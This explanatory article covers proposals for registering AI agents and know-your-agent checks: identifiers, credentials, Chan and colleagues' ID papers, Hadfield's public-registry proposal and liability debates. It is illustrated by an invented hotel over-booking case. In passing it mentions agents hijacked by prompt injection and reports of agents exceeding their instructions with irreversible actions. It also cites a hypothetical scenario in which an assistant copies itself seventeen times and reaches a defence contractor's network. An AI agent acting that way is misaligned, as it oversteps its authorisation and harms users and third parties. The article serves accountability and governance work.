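# Agent registries and know-your-agent checks: proposals to register AI agents and verify who operates them

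## What agent registration and know-your-agent checks are

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as buying, booking or sending messages, with limited human direction. Agent registration is the proposal that whoever runs an agent, or at least one above some level of capability or risk, should enter it in a record kept by a government or industry body. A know-your-agent (KYA) check is how a website, shop or bank finds out, before dealing with an agent, who runs it and what it has authority to do. The name copies "know your customer" (KYC), the duty of banks and similar firms to identify their customers and monitor their activity.

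Agent registration and know-your-agent checks depend on each other. A shop checking an agent needs a record to look up, and that record is of little use unless the shop can match it to the agent at its checkout.

### The parties, and forty hotel rooms

In an invented case, a small travel company runs a booking agent that it built on a much larger firm's language model. A customer asks for four rooms for a family wedding, but the agent reserves 40 at a hotel that has never dealt with the travel company. The hotel holds the rooms and turns other guests away, and 36 rooms are empty on the night.

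A developer builds the model or the agent product, so this case has two developers, the model firm and the travel company. The travel company is also the operator, the party that runs the agent and would be responsible for it in a registry. The wedding customer is the user, on whose behalf the agent acts. The hotel is the relying service, which has to decide whether to deal with the agent. One party often has more than one of these roles. For example, someone who downloads a model and runs it to do their own errands is both operator and user.

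The hotel receives a booking request from one running copy of the agent, called an instance, without meeting any of these people. The travel company may have hundreds of instances running at once.

### Identifiers, credentials and records

An identifier is a label. NIST's *Glossary*, which belongs to the digital identity guidelines of the US standards agency, defines it as a data object that belongs to a single entity in a given context and never to any other entity there. The entity can be a person, a device or even a single session, so an operator could label an agent as a product, or each instance separately. The glossary also has an entry for the pseudonymous identifier, a meaningless but unique label that lets a service connect several visits by one party without learning anything about that party. An agent with such a label gives the hotel something, since the hotel can recognise it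 next time and block it. It does not give the hotel anyone to send a bill to. (Researchers have proposed richer identifiers for AI systems, which point to further information.)

A credential is a signed statement about the agent. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025), the web standard for such statements, describes an issuer who makes the claims, a holder who keeps and presents them, and a verifier who checks them. For the booking agent, the issuer might be an identity-verification firm, the holder the travel company and the verifier the hotel. The holder need not be the one the credential describes. In the standard's example, a pet owner holds the pet's credentials, and a company could hold a software agent's credentials in much the same way.

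The hotel can check that a verifiable credential comes from the named issuer, has not been altered and is still current, but this does not establish that its claims are true, as Sporny and colleagues warn. The hotel must decide by its own rules which issuers to trust for which claims, since the standard does not set a method. An issuer that gave credentials to anyone with an email address would still produce ones that pass every technical test. Credentials can also be copied. NIST notes that a digital signature protects a message against alteration but not against replay, in which someone captures a valid message and sends it again. So the hotel also needs fresh proof that the sender controls the secret key that goes with the credential.

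A registry record links an agent to an accountable operator. It proves that somebody made an entry and, if the registrar checked it, that the entry was correct on the day of the check. Proving that the agent now asking for rooms is the one in the record also requires an identifier in the request and a credential that ties the agent to the record. An entry also doesn't show that the agent works properly. The travel company could correctly register an agent that confuses 4 with 40.

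### What people call a registry

Several quite different things go by the name of agent registry, and only some of them would help the hotel.

An accountability registry lets people outside the operator's business find out who is responsible for an agent. New York's RAISE Act creates something similar, but for developers of large models rather than operators of agents. The act reached its final form in March 2026 and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's published text requires large developers to file information on their owners and the names and details of three contacts, who must take inquiries from the state office that runs the scheme and from other government bodies.

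A directory lists agents so that others can find them. The best-known format comes from Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents from different companies work together. Google published it in 2025, and the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts it, counts more than 150 supporting organisations. Each agent that offers a service has an "agent card", a small file that gives its name, provider and skills, and explains how to connect to it. The provider can post the card on its own website or place it in a catalogue that other agents search by skill. The card is a self-description, though a catalogue's operator may vet the entries. The protocol's 2025 documentation does not specify how an agent gets into a catalogue.

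Directories also don't meet the hotel's need well, because an agent card describes the agent being called, and the hotel needs to know about the agent calling it. An agent that only makes bookings, and offers no service to other agents, may have no card at all.

An internal inventory lists an organisation's agents for its own staff. Microsoft's Agent 365 product includes an "agent registry" that lists every agent a company runs, including those from other vendors, so that administrators can see and govern them. If the travel company had such a list, an employee could use it to find the booking agent and switch it off, but an outsider could not consult it. Inventories still matter to accountability because a public record can only be as good as the operator's own knowledge of what it runs, and that knowledge goes out of date. Microsoft's registry flags "ownerless" agents, whose creators have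 left the organisation, and lets administrators assign them to someone new.

### Notification, registration and licensing

Under a duty of notification, the travel company would tell an authority that it intended to run a booking agent. Under registration, it would enter required information in a record and keep the entry current, but it could start work without approval. Under licensing, it would have to apply for approval and could not start without it. The OECD, the intergovernmental body for economic policy, describes licensing as a "go or don't go" process and advises governments to use it with restraint, because blocking entry to a market can do serious economic and social harm.

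Other fields define registration differently, which causes confusion when people borrow from them. In radiation safety, guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) distinguishes notification, which is a document telling the regulator what someone intends to do, from authorization, which is the regulator's written permission. Authorization takes the form of either a registration or a licence, depending on the risk. A clinic that "registers" its X-ray machine under this scheme has therefore obtained permission to use it. Someone who cites radiation safety as a model for registering AI agents may be asking for a permission requirement as well as a list.

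Even a simple list of agents can become a permit system. If the law bars unregistered agents from operating, and the registrar can refuse or remove entries, operators effectively need the registrar's permission. Much the same happens without a law if most hotels, shops and banks refuse unregistered agents. The practical test is whether anyone can stop an agent before it starts operating, and on what grounds.

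### From know your customer to know your agent

US banking rules show what know-your-agent checks would need to do for the analogy with know-your-customer (KYC) checks to hold. FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule*, a guide from the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, lists four requirements that amount to three steps: identify the customer, find the people who own or control it, and understand the relationship well enough to monitor it.

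*Recommendation 10* of the international standard against money laundering, as published by the Caribbean Financial Action Task Force (CFATF), calls on banks to verify that anyone who purports to act for a customer has the authority to do so, and to identify that person. The duty to verify authority can readily be applied to AI agents. For example, a travel company could sign a credential that lets an agent book up to four rooms for a customer, and the hotel's system could reject a request for 40. The duty to identify the go-between is harder to apply because an agent has no date of birth or home address, and NIST's identity guidelines also limit their subject to a natural person. The hotel therefore has to identify the agent's operator.

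Until May 2018, US banks did not have to know who owned or controlled a corporate customer, and criminals could reach the financial system through companies that hid their owners. To close this gap, banks must now identify anyone who holds 25 percent or more of such a company, and also one individual who runs it. A shop that accepts an AI agent by name, without knowing who operates it, is in roughly the same position as banks before 2018.

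Nobody holds shares in a booking agent, so the hotel can't apply the ownership test until it has traced the agent to the travel company. Control is the more useful idea, but several parties share it. The customer sets the task. The travel company writes the agent's instructions, connects it to hotels and can switch it off. The model firm can change the agent's behaviour by updating the underlying model. The best argument for recording the travel company as the operator is that it chose to let the agent make bookings and is in the best position to stop it.

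Banks monitor customers by learning what is normal for each one and looking into departures from it. A hotel could similarly hold an order and ask about it if an agent that usually books two rooms requests 40. But this works only if the agent's instances share a label or carry labels that lead to the same operator. If each instance uses a new pseudonym, the hotel may see what look like 40 unrelated bookings of one room each.

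How often to repeat the checks is unsettled even for banks. FinCEN's *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026) loosened a rule that required banks to identify and verify a company's owners every time it opened an account. Trade associations had complained for years that large clients open several accounts in a day, and that checking the same owners each time was expensive and revealed little. Banks may now check owners only when a company opens its first account, when they learn facts that cast doubt on the earlier information, and when their own risk procedures require it. In some of those later checks, they can reuse the old information if the customer confirms that it is still correct.

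The old rule would be impractical for agents, since one operator can start thousands of instances in an hour. A workable know-your-agent check would probably follow the new rule by identifying the operator once, letting its instances inherit the result, and checking again when something seems wrong. This approach is weaker for agents because they can change more between checks than a company's ownership usually does. The operator can swap the model or widen the agent's permissions in an afternoon.

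The US rule is also compulsory for banks, mutual funds, securities brokers and certain firms in the futures and commodities trade, but not for hotels. Identity-verification firms now sell know-your-agent services, but a hotel with no duty to check agents will do so only if it expects the check to prevent losses greater than the combined cost of the check and any lost bookings.

### Following the trail from the hotel

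To reach someone answerable for the 40 rooms, the hotel has to get through five lookups in order.

1. It needs to know that an agent made the booking, and which one. If the agent filled in the ordinary web form as a person would, and sent no identifier, the trail ends here, unless the payment or contact details lead somewhere.
2. It has to check the credential: who issued it, whether it is still valid, and whether the sender controlled the matching key. A thief with a copied key could pass this test, and the trail would then lead to an innocent company.
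3. It must find the operator's entry in a registry. There may be no entry, or the hotel may have no right to see it.
4. It has to reach a person. The entry may name an employee who left last year, or a shell company with no staff.
5. It needs to learn what the customer asked for and what authority the agent had. The travel company probably holds the instructions and the activity logs, and may have deleted them.

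New York's law would not help the hotel at the third lookup. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and it classifies developers as large if they had at least $500 million in revenue the previous year. Companies that only build applications on other firms' models fall outside the definition, according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so the travel company would not have to file. The model's developer might have to, but it probably has no record of the hotel and no power to cancel the reservation.

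The hotel has another step to trace if the travel company's agent hands the job to another company's agent, such as a group-booking specialist it found through a directory. The hotel's lookups then lead to the specialist, which can truthfully reply that it received an order for 40 rooms and filled it. The hotel can trace the order back to the travel company only if the specialist checked and recorded who sent it.

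If every link holds, the hotel has a name, a working telephone number and an account of what the customer requested. If it calls before the wedding, it can cancel the surplus rooms. Who pays for any that stay empty depends on the booking terms and on contract and liability law, not on the registry entry.

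## The academic proposal to give AI systems identifiers

The hotel can't look up who operates an agent if nothing in the booking request shows which agent sent it. Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, has worked on this problem with various co-authors. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed identifiers for agents, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs. A few months later, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) developed the identifier into a fairly detailed design. The idea of a separate ID for each running AI system comes from these two papers, although *IDs for AI Systems* credits Yonadav Shavit and co-authors with a preliminary discussion in 2023. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) then included IDs in a wider set of shared tools for dealing with agents,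 including ways to review an agent's actions and undo them.

These papers describe the identifiers that any register would need and what might persuade people to use them, but none proposes a public register. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* leaves open whether certain agent IDs should have one.

### Why each instance gets its own label

Chan and colleagues define an ID as a container for an instance's identifier and attributes, where attributes are any information relevant to that instance. An instance is roughly one chat session, with one user and one history of interaction. They compare the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and can be used to look up that plane's maintenance and incident history.

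The proposal goes down to this level because two copies of the same product can behave very differently. Their users may have given them different instructions. One may have malfunctioned, or an attacker may have hijacked it by prompt injection, planting text on a web page or in a message that the agent mistakes for an instruction. If the travel company has 300 sessions running and one of them has read a malicious page, the hotel would like to refuse only that one, but with a label that identifies only the product, it would have to accept or refuse all 300.

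Existing labels don't reliably identify individual agents. An API token, the key that a program presents when it uses a service, usually identifies a user or a device to that service only, so a hotel that revokes a token doesn't protect other hotels. A user account distinguishes one user's agents from another's, but doesn't distinguish between agents of the same user. Internet addresses change, and several people may share one. An agent could state its product name in each request, but an impostor could use the same name.

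Copying makes it harder to define an instance. If a user asks a chatbot to regenerate its answer and carries on from both versions, Chan and colleagues would treat these as two instances, each with its own ID and a link to their common ancestor. A saved session that the user reopens would keep its old ID, because its earlier incidents are still relevant. Agents can also start other agents. In one of the paper's scenarios, a scammer's agent creates several sub-agents, perhaps at different AI companies, and each makes fraudulent phone calls. The telephone company logs their IDs, and investigators follow the links between them back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that police could probably trace the internet addresses anyway, so the IDs might only save time.

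The obvious weakness of instance labels is that each new session gets a new one. Someone whose agent the hotel has blocked can start a new session, and the paper acknowledges that pasting in the old conversation would avoid the link to the earlier instance. The suggested ID format partly addresses this by joining a code for the whole system to a code for the instance, so a hotel could block at either level. But to keep out a troublesome operator that switches products, the hotel also needs a label for the operator.

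### What the label would lead to, and who would issue it

*Visibility into AI Agents* has the longest list of things an identifier might point to. It calls this information an "agent card", which is different from the A2A file of the same name. The card could cover the underlying system, such as its test results and previous incidents. It could describe the instance: its goal, the tools it can use, its permissions, how long it will run and how easily a human can oversee it. It could also name the people and companies involved, including the user, the developers, the firm that supplies the computing power and any people the agent has interacted with. A card with all of this would be intrusive and expensive to compile, and the paper suggests that the amount of detail should rise with the risk of the activity.

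The starting set in *IDs for AI Systems* is much shorter. It has a system card (a developer's published description of a system and its tests), a database of incidents involving the system, and links to the IDs of ancestor and descendant instances. It does not include the user's name. The paper says a user identifier may only be appropriate where the stakes are high, for example when a company's AI system works with critical infrastructure.

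The issuer would be the "deployer", the paper's term for an organisation that runs an AI system for users. The deployer is the natural choice because it can see when a session begins and can add the ID to whatever the agent sends out. When one company builds on another's model, both are deployers, and the company nearer the user should pass on the model firm's ID or link to it. In the hotel example, the travel company would therefore be the main issuer.

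An attacker may alter an ID on its way to a service, forge one in the issuer's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Chan and colleagues think existing technology can handle all three attacks, with encrypted connections against alteration, digital signatures against forgery, and methods from content provenance (which tie a record of origin to a file) against misuse of a genuine ID. They set aside whether the service should trust the issuer and whether the information in the ID is accurate.

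*Infrastructure for AI Agents* separates three things that the earlier papers had combined. The agent ID still holds the information about an agent. Certification covers claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use or how it treats sensitive data. Identity binding establishes who a person or company is and links that identity to the agent or its actions, much as licence plates and vehicle registries link cars to drivers. Binding matters most for accountability, because an ID without it doesn't show who is behind the agent.

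### The forty rooms, with an ID attached

Suppose the travel company adopts the scheme. When the wedding customer opens a chat and asks for four rooms, the company's software creates an identifier from a code for the booking agent and a code for the session. It adds links to the agent's documentation, its recorded incidents, and the ID the model firm issued for its own part of the work.

Suppose an AI agent sends a hotel a request for 40 rooms and includes its ID. The hotel's software confirms that a travel company signed the ID, that nobody has altered it, and that it belongs to the agent making the request. The hotel still has to decide whether to trust the travel company.

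Next, the software checks the incident records. If other hotels have reported this agent for inflated bookings, the hotel can ask for a deposit or call the company. If the records are empty, the order looks like any other large group booking. The short starting set of attributes does not show how many rooms the customer wanted, so the ID would probably not have prevented the mistake.

The ID becomes useful afterwards. The hotel has stored it with the reservation and, growing suspicious a week before the wedding, sends it to the travel company. The company finds the session, sees that the request was for four rooms, cancels the other 36 and shuts down that instance while leaving its other sessions running. If the same instance has also over-booked at two other hotels, they will report the same ID, and the company can see that one faulty agent caused all three disputes. Chan and colleagues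 describe a similar case, in which several online services report one malfunctioning agent, and note that the deployer might not respond. A hotel that gets no reply would still depend on identity binding to know which legal entity to pursue.

### Who would adopt identifiers without a law

An operator has little to gain from labelling its own agent, since the label mostly makes the operator easier to blame. Chan and colleagues suggest that operators would present an ID mainly because of pressure from the other party to a transaction.

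Services have the clearest motive to encourage the use of IDs, which would help them investigate incidents and turn away agents they don't trust. A hotel chain, for example, could build a fast booking interface that admits only agents with IDs. It could also let those agents skip CAPTCHAs, the tests websites use to screen out bots. Or it could limit how many requests per minute it accepts from visitors without agent IDs, which a person would hardly notice but an agent might. Large companies could avoid agents without IDs, and people's AI assistants could refuse to deal with them.

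*Infrastructure for AI Agents* also describes a motive for operators to accept binding. Customers may be more willing to hire an agent if they know that a person is ultimately responsible for it, just as identity checks on drivers reassure people who use ride-sharing apps. Platforms that suffer from fake accounts also have a reason to require binding.

Chan and colleagues return to HTTPS, the secure version of the web's basic protocol, as a precedent. It became the norm through pressure from browsers, search engines and other organisations, without a central enforcer. But conditions were more favourable for HTTPS than they are for AI identifiers. A few browser makers could warn almost every visitor to an insecure site, whereas a single hotel that refuses unlabelled agents may just lose bookings to competitors. Booking platforms and payment companies are closer to the browser makers' position.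 Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an ID is useful only if other parties recognise it, while a tool for reviewing or reversing an agent's actions helps even the first company that installs it.

A better interface may also lose its appeal over time. In 2024 agents had trouble with ordinary web pages, so a channel built for them was attractive. The 2025 paper warned that agents could soon handle interfaces built for humans, and that efforts to move them onto dedicated channels might therefore be urgent.

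*IDs for AI Systems* suggests that governments could require certain highly consequential services to obtain IDs from the AI systems they deal with. The duty would fall on the service, such as a bank, and not directly on the agent's operator. The paper expresses doubt that a universal requirement is warranted, and names two areas where IDs seem most useful: large financial transactions, and services through which an AI system can contact people, such as telephone networks and crowdwork platforms. It sets no threshold for a large transaction, so it is unclear whether booking 40 hotel rooms would count. For now, it recommends limited experiments in which services might slow down agents without IDs but would still let them in.

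*Visibility into AI Agents* also raises two milder possibilities: considering compliance when deciding the liability of people who run their own agents, and applying rules only to businesses above a certain size. Chan argues in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* that private actors are well placed to provide most of the systems agents need, though governments may still have important roles.

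### The privacy objection

Chan and colleagues describe several ways that records linked to an agent's ID could reveal information about its user, even if the ID itself is a random string. Timestamps and incident reports could give away who was using the agent. The deployer may keep a database that matches IDs to user accounts, which hackers could steal or an overreaching government could demand. Services could also record which IDs they have seen, much as websites use cookies to track people. This last risk is small for a ten-minute session but much larger for a personal assistant that runs for years. Advertisers or political campaigns that recognised such an assistant could try to influence it and, through it, the user.

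*Visibility into AI Agents* describes a broader problem. If agents do much of what people now do themselves, information about agents is almost the same as information about their users. It may even be easier to collect, because so much agent activity passes through a few deployers.

To protect privacy, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* mainly proposes limiting the information that is collected and who can see it. An ID could reveal different attributes to different parties, so that only a public authority could see the user's identity. The paper also suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the identity and release it when needed, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. It accepts that binding an agent to an identity will be wrong for some uses, since a loss of anonymity can endanger people and discourage whistleblowers.

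This reply is reasonable as far as it goes, but it only moves the sensitive database to a new owner. *IDs for AI Systems* acknowledges that once someone has obtained a user's identity, it may be difficult to stop them from passing it on. The paper also raises a worry about choice that it does not really answer. If agents with IDs come to deal mainly with each other, people who dislike the scheme may have to join it anyway or put up with an agent that most services shun. The paper describes the overall effect of such a split as unclear. A service might also rank users by the information in their agents' IDs and unfairly turn some away.

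### Cost and false information

The extra work seems modest for a large deployer, since requests to services are already text and an ID adds only a little more, though the papers don't estimate the amount. The burden would be heavier for people who run agents on their own machines, with no deployer to issue IDs. If services required IDs, these people could lose access or have to switch to a big provider whose practices they dislike. The proposed solution is an automatic issuer modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites free security certificates.

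Free agent IDs modeled on Let's Encrypt would solve the problem of cost but reduce accountability. Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls a web address, not who the applicant is, so an agent ID issued the same way would be only a pseudonym. Establishing a legal identity takes money and effort from the applicant, and the 2024 papers don't explain how to make it cheap and easy for a hobbyist.

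False information is a harder problem, and it sometimes results from neglect. Chan and colleagues observe that by April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card from the original launch, so an ID that linked to the card would have described an older model. They propose regular audits. They also worry that stolen or forged IDs could lead to accusations against innocent users who lack the expertise to show that the system is at fault. They advise investigators not to treat an ID as the only or conclusive evidence.

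Certifiers can also fail. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without doing any checks. A 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman, which the paper cites, found that sites with TRUSTe's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one, probably because a certificate that is easy to get is most useful to sites with something to hide. The paper suggests overseeing certifiers and requiring them to disclose their methods. Both measures seem necessary, but they would bring back some of the outside authority that a voluntary scheme was meant to avoid.

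### Refinements since 2025

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, including Chan, 2025) addresses permission. It extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind "log in with" buttons and apps' requests to see a calendar. The user signs a credential that contains the agent's ID and the limits on what the agent may do. A service can then verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific user, and that the user has allowed this particular action. In the paper's example, an agent books a holiday. Instead of pasting a card number into the agent's instructions and hoping that nothing goes wrong, the user authorises purchases on a particular booking site, which stores the card and enforces a spending limit.

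This would give the hotel the four-room limit that the 2024 starting set lacked. But the credential leads the hotel to the user, and the wedding customer did nothing wrong. The link to the user may also be weak, since South and colleagues allow it to rely on something as ordinary as an email account.

The most developed response to the privacy objection, described in Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), came out of a two-day workshop in August 2026 with 25 participants from universities, AI companies, industry, and regulatory and standards bodies. (Gillian Hadfield also co-wrote the 2025 infrastructure paper and has separately proposed that governments register agents.) Each agent would register with a third party, which would record the person or company responsible for it and issue a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". A hotel that saw the identifier would learn only that someone is responsible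 for the agent. If the agent caused harm, the hotel could ask the registry to trace it. The registry could also hold a profile of the agent, including its underlying model and the scope of its authority, and a neutral party could keep the most sensitive data until a legal process required it.

The registry, which was an open question in 2025, is now central to the design. Hadfield and colleagues think it could begin with industry adoption and would need no new law or government body. Checks would be optional, so a hotel could ignore identity, confirm only that an identifier exists, or ask for parts of the profile. Optional checks keep friction low, but they leave the old problem of incentives unsolved.

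In existing login standards, "pairwise" means that each service sees a different label for the same person, so two services can't use the label to match their records. If the workshop's design works this way, it prevents cookie-style tracking, but three hotels could no longer quote the same ID in their complaints, as they do in the 2024 scheme, and only the registry could connect the reports. The article also calls for a system that can follow agents as people copy, split and merge them, and that works equally well for an agent that exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years, but it does not explain how to build one.

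Engineers have started to write specifications. *Agent Identity Registry* (Drake, 2026) proposes a registry that issues standard login tokens, so that email providers and other services could use their existing software to check an agent. *AGTP-IDENTIFIERS* (2026) would build a chain of identifiers into the protocol that agents use, partly for disputes in which an operator disowns an agent's action. Both are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and neither is a standard.

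The choice of design matters because networks are slow to replace a bad one. Chan and colleagues give the example of the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell each other where to send traffic. The protocol has no way to verify these announcements, and in 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally took it down worldwide. Networks have since been slow to adopt a verifiable version.

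NIST may have some influence over the choice. Its cybersecurity centre has proposed a project on how to identify and authorise software and AI agents, according to The Digital Chamber, a trade association that commented on the proposal in April 2026. The project would initially cover agents deployed within enterprises, so it probably wouldn't address the hotel's problem of an unknown agent from an unknown company.

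## Hadfield's proposal for government registration of agents

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics at Johns Hopkins University, proposes a legal requirement for operators to enter their agents in a public register. Anyone doing business with an agent would have to check for the entry first. Under the identifier schemes, a business such as a hotel decides for itself whether to serve an agent that has no label.

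### From models to agents

Hadfield first proposed a registry for models, together with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, and Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (July 2023) called on governments to register models slightly more capable than GPT-4, then the most advanced available. Developers would confidentially tell a secure government office how large each model was, how they had trained it and on what data, and what they knew it could do. The law would also forbid anyone to use an unregistered model, so customers would have a reason to ask for proof of registration.

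*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), a longer report that Hadfield co-wrote, adds detail to the proposal. Developers would register a model before releasing it and review the entry twice a year, but they would not have to pass a test or obtain a licence. Those that failed to comply would pay a percentage of their annual turnover.

A month later, Hadfield's *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents* (2024) extended the idea from models to agents. Hadfield explains in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) that a model register's contents can stay secret because its purpose is to let the government see what companies are building, but an agent register has to be public because people need it to find out whom to sue.

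### Why markets would need a register

A hotel can take a booking from a company it has never met because it can sue if the company doesn't pay. To sue, it needs the company's legal name and an address for the court papers, and US states require companies to register both. Registration and trade were already connected in ancient Athens, where, as Hadfield and Koh recount in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), a man had to register in his father's village unit to become a citizen, and he needed citizenship to own land or enforce a contract in court.

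Agents make it harder to find the person to sue. In mid-2025, agents such as OpenAI's Operator could not buy a plane ticket until the user typed in a name and card details, so the purchase could still be traced to a person. Hadfield expects developers to remove that step. Her example is a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, now head of AI at Microsoft, in which someone gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The agent would have to sign supply contracts, arrange warehousing, set prices and perhaps hire people. A supplier with an unpaid invoice might have no idea who started the agent. Even if the supplier could trace that person, the search would cost money, and Hadfield points out that people enforce legal rules less often when enforcement is expensive.

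This part of the argument is weaker when an agent pays by card or bank transfer, since a bank has already identified the account holder. But the hotel can't see the bank's records and would usually need a court's help to get the name.

Registration would supply the name directly. In Hadfield and Koh's account, the simplest version ties each agent to a person or company legally accountable for everything it does. Alternatively, the law could make the agent itself a legal person, as it did with corporations, and let creditors sue it by name. The agent would then need its own assets or insurance to pay damages. Hadfield sees a reasonable chance that the law will have to make agents legal persons if they become as independent as their developers hope, because tracing every transaction back to an individual is slow and costly.

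Operators who want to stay hidden have little reason to register, so Hadfield would make registration a condition of doing business. Employers already have to check that new workers are allowed to work, and banks have to check that companies opening accounts are properly registered. Anyone dealing with an agent would have a similar duty to check its registration. Hadfield notes that, in the version of the scheme for AI models, such checks reduce the burden on the state and put pressure on foreign developers, who must register to reach the country's customers. Both advantages should also apply to agents.

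In Hadfield's view, the register has to be public because a private scheme can govern only its own members and the parties to a transaction. Private rules would not be enough if the travel company and the hotel belonged to rival schemes, or if the agent harmed a bystander who belonged to neither.

### An unregistered agent at the hotel

Suppose such a law is in force and the travel company has not registered its booking agent. When the agent tries to book four rooms, the hotel's software checks the registry, finds no entry and refuses. The agent can still compare prices or write itineraries, but no hotel may lawfully sell it a room, so it has lost most of its value to the company.

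The same check would let a government stop an agent that had already registered. If the agent broke the rules on conduct, or its training did not meet legal requirements, the registrar could revoke its entry and hotels would turn it away. Hadfield calls this a form of "off-switch". How fast it worked would depend on how often services checked. For models, Hadfield suggests that customers might verify registration with every request. A hotel that checked an agent only once a month could keep serving it for weeks after its entry was revoked. Revocation would also affect users who had done nothing wrong, such as a customer whose agent had booked flights but not yet a hotel.

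Hadfield leaves several practical points open. The 2024 article would require anyone who transacts with an agent to check its registration, even someone selling a second-hand bicycle. The 2026 paper's parallel duty for models covers only commercial buyers. Neither addresses what happens if a hotel accepts an unregistered agent's booking. If the contract is void, a hotel that the agent deceived loses its money. If the contract is valid, the hotel has less reason to check unless it also faces a fine. The hotel also cannot check an agent that it mistakes for a person.

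The check also does little about harm outside a transaction. An agent can break into a computer network without showing the owner a registration. The owner could look the agent up in a public register, but only with an identifier, which an intruder has no reason to leave behind. Hadfield's 2026 argument about agents mainly concerns economic dealings, where it works best.

### Whether ordinary liability would be enough

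Existing law may already make the right person pay. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib's *How to Count AIs* (2026) quotes Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, who has argued that the key question about robots is how to allocate rights and duties among human beings. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the common law of agency, under which a principal must honour agreements its agent makes within the authority the principal gave or appeared to give. A court would probably treat an AI agent as the instrument of the company that deployed it and hold the company to the deal. On this view, the travel company owes for 40 rooms, much as it would if a clerk had typed the wrong number.

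*Acting with AI* (2026) adapts existing legal doctrines to injuries involving AI agents. If someone used the agent only as a tool, the ordinary rules on defective products and missing warnings apply. If the person and the agent planned the work together, courts can draw on the law on independent contractors, professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation. An agent that drifts from its task resembles an employee who strays from the job. Employers are usually liable for a minor detour but not for a "frolic" of the employee's own, and the paper combines this distinction with strict product liability. Courts would use the interaction log to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorised.

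One of Hadfield's two replies is that a victim has to find the defendant before any of these doctrines can help. This seems right, and the reliance on logs makes it more important, since the operator will often hold the log and the victim has to know whom to ask for it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) agrees that unless infrastructure ties an agent to a legal principal in real time, neither the harm nor the value the agent produces reaches a clearly identifiable person.

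The other reply is that courts rarely hold people responsible for what they could not have foreseen, and agents act unpredictably. An operator might also escape liability by showing that the agent exceeded its authority. This reply has become weaker since 2024 because, as *Law at the Speed of AI* notes, published incidents now show agents exceeding their instructions and taking irreversible actions, so an operator knows or ought to know about the risk. The reply is also an argument for changing the liability rules, which a register would not do by itself. If the rules do not make the travel company liable, the register would give the hotel the name of a company that owes it nothing. Hadfield accepts that liability is a separate choice for legislators.

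Arbel and colleagues doubt that human liability will be enough even with perfect tracing. In their opening scenario, set in 2030, a user accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up their home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and calls on other companies' agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection. Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which ties each action to a human, from "thick" identity, which identifies a lasting agent with coherent goals, which the law can punish or reward. They think the law needs both, because agents will make many decisions that no human reviews.

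Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It would hold money and computing power, and it could act legally only by presenting its own digital certificate. The AIs would guard the certificate carefully, because they could lose the resources they need if they shared it with an AI that had different goals. So the law would not have to define which copies count as one agent. Hadfield had called that question "thorny" in 2024 but thought the law could settle it by drawing artificial boundaries, as it does for companies. The A-corp is an ingenious way to draw them, but it relies on an untested prediction about how AIs would organise themselves. It also has the same gap as Hadfield's check, because the agent on the contractor's network could have acted without presenting a certificate.

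### The burden on small developers

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told Axios (2023) that he did not want an onerous AI regime that only the major companies could comply with. Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic senator working with him on AI legislation, said there was a way to include players with fewer resources but did not describe it. Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, argues in *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* that a startup may choose to stay small to avoid the costs that come with success. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in startups, argues that startups and open-source developers have the fewest ways to escape state AI rules because they can't easily withdraw a product from one state or pass the costs on to customers.

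These critics were discussing licences and state AI rules in general, which can demand much more than an entry in a register. Hadfield and her co-authors have also tried to keep the burden low. The 2023 proposal applied only to developers of very large models, and McKernon and colleagues propose collecting only the information the register needs, most of which developers already have.

The proposal for agents lacks the first of these protections. The 2024 article proposes registering agents "set loose to autonomously participate in transactions online" and sets no minimum size, so a travel company with two employees would have to register. The form might take ten minutes. The larger risk is that a mistake in the company's entry could shut its agent out of every hotel at once. Small hotels would also need software to check registrations, and many would probably leave the checks to a large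 booking platform.

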